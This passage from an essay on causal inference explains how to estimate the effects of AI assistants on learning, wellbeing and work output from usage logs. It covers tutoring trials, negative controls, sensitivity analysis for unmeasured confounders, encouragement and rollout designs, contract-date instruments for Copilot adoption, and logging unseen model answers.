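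Comparing only the students who stay can understate the software's effect, because students leave the programme by doing well. Suppose students leave when they score 50, and the software adds 5 points. Two students in the control group score 47 and 40, so both stay. Two similar students who use the software score 52 and 45, so the first leaves. The remaining treated student's 45 is only 1.5 points above the control average of 43.5. Oreopoulos and Low kept everyone in the analysis for this reason, although dropping the leavers would have barely changed their overall estimate.

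The trial is also a weak check on a later observational study of the practice site. According to Khan Academy's *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms*, that study covered about 200,000 students, who used the site for 10 to 15 minutes a week on average. It estimated a gain of 0.0047 standard deviations per hour of practice, while the trial implies 0.0072. But the trial's 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.015, so the trial is also consistent with no effect or with an effect three times the observational estimate.

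None of these figures isolates the effect of the AI tutor. Although 96% of students in the matched second-year records tried Khanmigo, the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that keen students use it as a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way." An analysis of the chat log would therefore compare keen students with the rest. Among students assigned to the programme, each extra weekly chat was associated with scores 0.006 standard deviations higher, but with no gain once the researchers controlled for the number of skills mastered. That adjustment would hide any benefit that came from chats helping students to master skills.

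*Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports an experiment that separated the effect of AI from that of practice by randomly assigning more than 6,000 students to practice software with or without an AI tutor. Students with the tutor attempted fewer questions but correctly answered a larger share of the ones they reached. In the log, the tutor could look harmful on the first measure and helpful on the second, so the experiment also included a test a week later.

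### Encouragement and guidance in Chile

In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) reports two trials with an assistant he built for an econometrics course at a Chilean university. In the first, a random third of students received emails encouraging them to use it before the midterm exam. The emails raised the share who reported using it by 11 percentage points but did not improve exam results. In the second, about half the students received advice before the final exam on using the assistant as a tutor, for example by asking it for practice questions and feedback. Their scores were 0.21 standard deviations higher than the other students', and their chance of passing the exam was 12 percentage points higher.

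Gallegos infers that learning gains come more from guidance than from adoption. The second trial is evidence that guidance helps, but the first provides little evidence about adoption. If using the assistant raised a student's score by 0.3 standard deviations, an increase of 11 percentage points in the share of students using it would raise the average score by only 0.03 standard deviations. With 303 students, the standard error of a simple comparison is about 0.12, so the first trial could easily have failed to detect a useful effect.

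The assistant kept no record of individual use, so Gallegos relied on surveys. A log of visits would not have been enough anyway, because students who open an assistant equally often can use it in very different ways. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found something similar with 211 American undergraduates. Permission to use AI while studying a new topic raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, though only 68% of those permitted used it. If permission had no effect on students who didn't use AI, the effect on those who did was about 0.40 standard deviations.

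The gains lasted for at least a week among students who mainly asked the AI to explain things. Students who mainly had it write for them produced better essays at first, but this advantage disappeared when they had to write without it. Students chose how to use the AI, so the difference in results may partly reflect existing differences between the two groups.

### What an expert would rank first

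A manager studying output can find most of the important covariates in company records. The lists below give suggested covariates for wellbeing and learning, based on the confounders in these studies. All should date from before the person started using the product.

| Rank | For wellbeing | In a chatbot's log? | For learning | In a tutoring product's log? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loneliness and mood in earlier surveys | No | Earlier test scores | If the school supplies them |
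| 2 | Recent bereavement, break-up, illness or job loss | No | Teacher, class and school | Yes, for school accounts |
| 3 | Time spent with friends and family | No | Lesson time set aside for the product | No |
| 4 | Therapy or medication | No | Motivation and attendance | No |
| 5 | Reason for trying the chatbot | No | Help at home | No |

The log contains none of the five covariates for wellbeing and at most two of the five for learning. The earlier value of the outcome is again the most important covariate. In the ChatGPT trial, a person who started one point lonelier than another finished 0.88 points lonelier on average. In the Tennessee trial, among students who used the software, a student who started one point higher in maths than another finished about 0.85 points higher on average. Khan Academy imports students' test scores to choose their exercises, so its records contain the most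 important covariate for learning. A student's personal ChatGPT account usually contains neither test scores nor a teacher's name.

Conversations don't fill the gap, although people tell chatbots about deaths and break-ups. They mention these events after they have started using the chatbot, and non-users have no conversations to compare. An analyst could identify the bereaved users but would have no way to find bereaved non-users to match with them.

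## Checks and study designs that address unmeasured confounding

An analyst who cannot measure a confounder can still check the data for signs of it, or calculate how strong it would have to be to change a decision. When possible, it is better to study people whose access to the assistant depended on chance, or on a date set without regard to their work.

### Outcomes that an assistant cannot affect

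A negative control is usually an outcome that the treatment cannot affect but that the suspected confounders can. If adjustment has made the groups comparable, the estimated effect on this outcome should be zero. *A systematic approach to improving the reliability and scale of evidence* (2018), which compares treatments for depression, uses 52 such outcomes, including ingrown nails, which no depression treatment causes. If patients on one drug seem to get more ingrown nails, they must differ from the other patients in some other way, such as how often they see a doctor.

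The simplest negative control in a study of an assistant is activity before adoption, which works like the placebo test on trainees' 1975 earnings. The analyst treats the tasks each worker finished in the last month before time zero as the outcome and adjusts for covariates from earlier months.

Passing this test does not rule out confounders that appear later. In the hypothetical firm, an unlogged deadline in the week of adoption raises the estimated effect from 1 task a week to 1.8 but does not change the previous month's output. *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (2020) recommends a control that shares the main outcome's unmeasured confounders. For deadlines, this could be the number of tasks people finish in the same weeks on a secure system where the firm blocks the assistant.

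According to the review, a negative control also needs enough statistical power. Suppose a deadline adds half a task a week on the secure system, and deadlines are 40 percentage points more common among adopters. The assistant will then appear to add 0.2 of these tasks a week. If the weekly count has a standard deviation of 2, a comparison of 1,800 matched pairs has a standard error of about 0.07 and will detect this false effect about 85% of the time. In a firm a tenth of the size, the standard error is 0.21 and the test will miss the effect about five times in six. Analysts should therefore report the confidence interval for a negative control as well as whether it passed.

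A failed negative-control test does not identify the cause. *Evaluating the impact of instrumental variables in propensity score models* (2024) attributes leftover bias on negative controls both to unmeasured confounding and to poor handling of measured confounders. Running the test with both matching and machine learning helps distinguish these causes. If only one method finds a false effect, it has probably handled the recorded covariates badly. If both find the same false effect, a missing confounder is more likely, although both may have relied on the same badly constructed covariate. The control may also be unsuitable. If workers use the time the assistant saves them for tasks on the secure system, its effect on those tasks is real.

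An analyst with many negative controls can measure how far the false effects typically are from zero and widen the main confidence interval to match, as the depression study does. A treatment can also serve as a negative control if it cannot affect the outcome. Heilman and colleagues used Copilot for office programs as a negative control in their study of pull requests.

A very large test can still miss bias if it compares the wrong people. Young and Dillon compared 423,695 devices that did not receive the Windows feature in the trial with 424,483 devices in the other sample whose users had not turned it on. They found no detectable difference in either outcome, yet their estimate for the targeted outcome was 11 percentage points too large. Neither group included anyone who had chosen the feature, so the test could show that the two samples were alike but not that people who chose the feature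 resembled everybody else.

### How strong a missing confounder would have to be

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst supposes that a confounder is missing and calculates how far it could have moved the estimate. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that the size of the hidden bias is

|hidden bias| = |ρ| × C_Y × C_D × S

The terms are:

- C_Y², the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the confounder would explain, after the covariates and the treatment have explained what they can;
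- C_D², the improvement in predicting treatment. For the ATT, this is the proportional rise in the average odds of treatment, e/(1 − e), when the confounder joins the covariates. For the ATE, it is the proportional rise in the average of 1/(e(1 − e));
- ρ, the correlation between the errors that omitting the confounder causes in the outcome model and in the weights;
- S, the standard deviation of the outcome model's errors multiplied by the typical size of the weights (their root mean square).

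Only S can be estimated from the log. The analyst has to set upper limits for the other terms, and the formula then gives an upper limit for the bias. Setting ρ to 1 gives the worst case. Even a confounder that affects both adoption and output causes no bias if the two kinds of error are unrelated.

In the firm, deadlines explain 4.4% of the remaining variation in output and raise the average odds of adoption by 38%. With S at 11.9 tasks, the bias can be at most √0.044 × √0.38 × 11.9, or about 1.5 tasks a week. The actual bias is 0.8 tasks a week because ρ is about 0.5.

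An analyst whose log omits deadlines cannot calculate these figures, but can choose plausible limits for them by leaving out a recorded covariate, such as job grade, and seeing how much it would have explained. Expert judgement can also inform the limits. For example, a manager might be confident that no unrecorded reason could more than triple a worker's odds of adopting, or cut them to less than a third. Chernozhukov and colleagues show how to convert such a judgement into a limit on C_D², which in this firm would be 0.50.

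### Testing against the cost of a licence

Analysts often summarise the result as a robustness value. This is the share of the remaining variation in both outcome and treatment that a confounder would have to explain to bring the estimate to zero. For treatment, the share is C_D²/(1 + C_D²). The same calculation works for any other threshold. If r is the share and the gap is the distance from the estimate to the threshold, the analyst solves

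r/√(1 − r) = gap/(|ρ| × S)

The firm's estimate is 1.8 tasks a week. With ρ set to 1, a confounder would have to explain 14% of both to bring it to zero. But if a licence pays for itself only when the assistant adds at least 1.5 tasks a week, the estimate has to fall by only 0.3 to reach that threshold, and a confounder that explains 2.5% of both is enough. After allowing for sampling error, an even weaker confounder would be enough, because the 95% confidence interval already starts at about 1.5. The true effect is 1 task a week, so an employer who saw only the 14% figure might buy licences that lose money.

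The Windows results show that a test against zero can mislead, because the estimate that matched the trial looked much more fragile than one that was too high. Young and Dillon set ρ to 0.5. A confounder that explained 1.31% of the remaining variation in both treatment and the general outcome would have erased the estimate that matched the trial, and 0.60% would have made the confidence interval include zero. For the targeted outcome, where the estimate was 54 points and the trial's figure was 43, a confounder would have had to explain 74.8%.

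The contrast arises mainly because the feature changed the general outcome by only about 0.03 standard deviations but the targeted one by 3.6. A weak confounder could explain the smaller estimate, even if that estimate is correct. The larger one would still be far from zero if it were a quarter too high.

The accurate estimate looks fragile largely because ρ was set cautiously at 0.5. Total device use, the strongest recorded confounder of the general outcome, explained about 2.3% of the remaining variation in the outcome and 1.3% of that in treatment. With ρ at 0.5, a missing confounder of the same strength could move the estimate by about 0.27, more than the whole effect of 0.21. At the ρ measured for device use, 0.10, the shift would be only about 0.06.

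If the targeted estimate is tested against 43 points instead of zero, a much weaker confounder could account for the difference. It would have to explain about 26% of both treatment and outcome by the formula above, or 15% by the simpler formula in Young and Dillon's appendix. That is still far more than any recorded covariate explained, so a better threshold would not have exposed the error. Young and Dillon recommend testing against the cost of treatment and checking how well the covariates predict the outcome. The second check would have raised doubts here because, among devices with the feature, the covariates predicted the targeted outcome barely better than guessing.

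### Invitations, rollouts and outages

Companies cannot randomise everything they want to study. In an example from *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML*, Booking.com cannot force customers to add a product such as a taxi transfer to a hotel booking. The paper notes that a company could use an encouragement design, in which it randomly chooses which customers to encourage.

A firm could email a random half of its 10,000 workers an invitation to try the assistant. If the email raises adoption by 10 percentage points and average output by 0.1 tasks a week, dividing the second figure by the first gives an effect of 1 task a week. Deadlines do not distort this estimate, because they are equally common in both halves. Although analysts should leave the invitation out of a match, they can use it by itself to estimate the assistant's effect.

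The calculation assumes that the email affects output only by getting people to use the assistant, and that it puts nobody off using it. Small violations matter because the analyst divides by the small increase in use caused by the email. If the email included advice on managing time, and this alone added 0.02 tasks, the estimate would rise from 1 to 1.2. The division also magnifies noise. With 10,000 people and a standard deviation of 4 tasks among similar workers, the standard error would be about 0.8, too large to detect an effect of 1 task. The first Chilean tutoring trial had the same weakness. The estimate also applies only to people whom an email can persuade, who may benefit less than those who sought out the assistant themselves.

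Staggered access avoids the problem of weak invitations. The firm gives licences to teams in a random order over several months, and compares teams that have them with teams still waiting. This comparison is valid only if the waiting teams don't borrow their colleagues' access or postpone work until their own licences arrive. If managers choose the order, the analyst must also assume that output in the early and late teams would have followed parallel trends without the assistant, which is doubtful if the busiest teams go first.

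An outage takes the assistant away from people who would have used it, so the analyst can compare the change in regular users' output during the outage with the change among non-users. The outage must be unrelated to workload, which may not be true if heavy demand caused it. It must also affect only the assistant, because a fault that also disables the code repository would make the assistant look far more valuable than it is. During a short outage, people may put off the tasks they normally give to the assistant and catch up the next day, so the analyst should include the following days. The 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 was long enough to avoid this problem.

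### Contract dates as a source of chance

Companies' purchasing routines can also create useful differences in when they adopt AI assistants. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied how GitHub Copilot affected hiring at 5,414 multinational firms. All of them already paid for GitHub's code-hosting service, and the dates for reviewing that contract were set before Copilot's business version launched in January 2023. Large firms need legal, security and finance staff to approve new software, and a contract review already brings these people together, so it is an easy time to add Copilot.

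In ordinary comparisons, technical hiring at firms that eventually adopted Copilot fell by 10.1% relative to other firms after November 2022, while their technical headcount rose by 6.7%. An analyst could have concluded from these figures either that AI reduces employment or that it increases it. Both figures partly reflect a surge in hiring at the adopting firms in 2021, before Copilot's business version was on sale.

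Raymond and Dillon instead compared firms that had reached their review with firms that had not. A year after the review, firms were 19 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot and were hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers. Dividing the effect on hiring by the effect on adoption, in quarterly data, gives a 29% fall in hiring at firms that adopted because of the review, with a 95% interval from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. The evidence that reviews reduced hiring is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much adoption reduced it. They detected no change in departures or in total technical headcount.

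The design needs several assumptions:

- hiring and adoption at firms with early and late reviews would have followed parallel trends without the reviews;
- firms did not change their hiring or adoption in anticipation of a review;
- reviews affected hiring only through Copilot;
- no firm adopted later because of its review;
- hiring depends on whether a firm has Copilot, not on how long it has had it.

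Raymond and Dillon tested some of these. Among firms without Copilot, about 4% adopted it in each month before the review, and adoption jumped sharply in the review month, so there is no sign that firms anticipated the review. Firms with early reviews were larger because GitHub's sales staff had pursued the biggest accounts early in the year. Allowing for different trends by size and sector changed the estimated effect of a review by at most 0.008 on a logarithmic scale, or about 0.8%.

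Raymond and Dillon also used negative controls, which can test designs like theirs as well as ordinary adjustment. *Negative Control Falsification Tests for Instrumental Variable Designs* (2023) explains that if a review might affect hiring by some other route, the analyst can find a variable related to that route and check that review dates do not predict it. For example, a general hiring freeze at the time of the review should also reduce the hiring of accountants, but Raymond and Dillon found no reduction.

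Reviews that took place before the business version's launch had no effect on technical hiring either. This second check is limited because it could follow firms for only two quarters after a review, whereas the fall in hiring after the launch emerged in the third and fourth quarters. Raymond and Dillon argue that a budget cut made at the review would reduce hiring sooner, which is plausible, but the check cannot rule out a cut that took longer to affect hiring.

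### Logging the answer that the user did not see

Assistants generate answers partly at random, which creates chance differences in what users see. In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) propose also recording, for each interaction, an item that the system could have shown but did not, and the ratio of the probability of showing that item to the probability of showing the one the user saw.

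Suppose a tutoring assistant drafts two answers to each question, one with a worked example and one without, and picks one at random, with a higher chance of picking the worked example when the question is hard. Half the questions are hard, but the log does not record which.

| Question | Chance of showing the worked example | Next exercise correct, with worked example | Next exercise correct, without |
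|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Easy | 20% | 90% | 80% |

Worked examples raise success by 10 percentage points for both kinds of question. In the raw log they appear to do harm, because students who saw one succeed 58% of the time and the others 72%. If the log contains the ratio of probabilities, the analyst can weight each answer by one divided by its chance of being shown. The success rates become 70% with worked examples and 60% without, which gives the correct effect even if the log doesn't record difficulty. The weighting works because only chance decides which answer the student sees once the pair and the probabilities are fixed.

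For a chatbot that writes a single answer, the company can send the same prompt to the same model again and store the second answer without showing it to the user. Either answer was equally likely to be the one shown, so the analyst needs no weights. To estimate the effect of a worked example, the analyst drops pairs in which both answers have one or neither does, because they contain no information about that effect. Sending the prompt many times shows how often the model would have included a worked example.

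Every run must use the same model version, prompt and randomness setting. Athey and colleagues suggest checking that where repeated runs include a worked example 70% of the time, about 70% of the answers users actually saw also include one. The unseen answer can also serve as a negative control for an ordinary regression. It cannot have influenced the user, so if its features predict the outcome, the system has been giving different kinds of answer to different kinds of people.

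This method estimates the combined effect of a content feature, such as a friendly tone or a worked example, and whatever usually accompanies it. If answers with worked examples are also longer, the estimate includes the effect of length. This estimate is useful to a company deciding whether to steer its model towards worked examples, but a psychologist who wanted to isolate the effect of the examples themselves would need further data.

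The method cannot estimate the effect of using an assistant rather than not using one, because both answers in a pair come from the assistant and non-users have no answers to compare. The deadline that led someone to open the assistant does not bias the comparison between answers, because it is the same whichever answer appears. Estimating the effect of use requires randomising access. For example, a company could hide the assistant's button in a random share of sessions and log the probability of hiding it.

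### A protocol for a log study

A firm that plans to use both adjustment methods could combine them with these checks in the following order. It would test the negative controls before estimating effects on the main outcomes, so that nobody can excuse a failed check because the main estimate looks attractive.

| Step | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the estimand, time zero, the outcomes, the effect that would justify the cost, and the largest difference between methods that would not matter. | Changing the question or the margin to suit the results; sorting people by their later behaviour |
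| 2. Ask experts and users why people adopt the assistant. Survey workers about any reasons the log omits before they get access, then rank the covariates. | Bias from known confounders that the firm could have recorded |
| 3. Look for random invitations, staggered access or outside dates. If the assumptions are credible, make this the main analysis. | Hidden bias, for the people whose use the design changed |
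| 4. Hide the outcomes, match, check balance and overlap, and fix the sample. | Large recorded differences between the groups; comparisons with people unlike any adopter; choosing a match by its result |
| 5. Run the negative controls with both methods. | Bias on the control outcomes larger than their confidence intervals allow |
| 6. Release the main outcomes. Apply the match and several well-tuned learners to the same people, and test the differences against the margin. | Misspecification that affects the methods differently by more than the margin |
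| 7. Calculate how strong a missing confounder would have to be to move the estimate to zero, and to the effect that would justify the cost. | Confounders weaker than those limits |
| 8. Report every planned estimate, including those that disagree. | Selective reporting |

If both methods fail at step 5, the firm should not treat the main estimate as the assistant's effect until it has found out why they failed. If a plausible confounder could reverse the decision at step 7, a larger log will not help. The firm could instead allocate its next batch of licences by lottery and compare the workers who win with those who lose.
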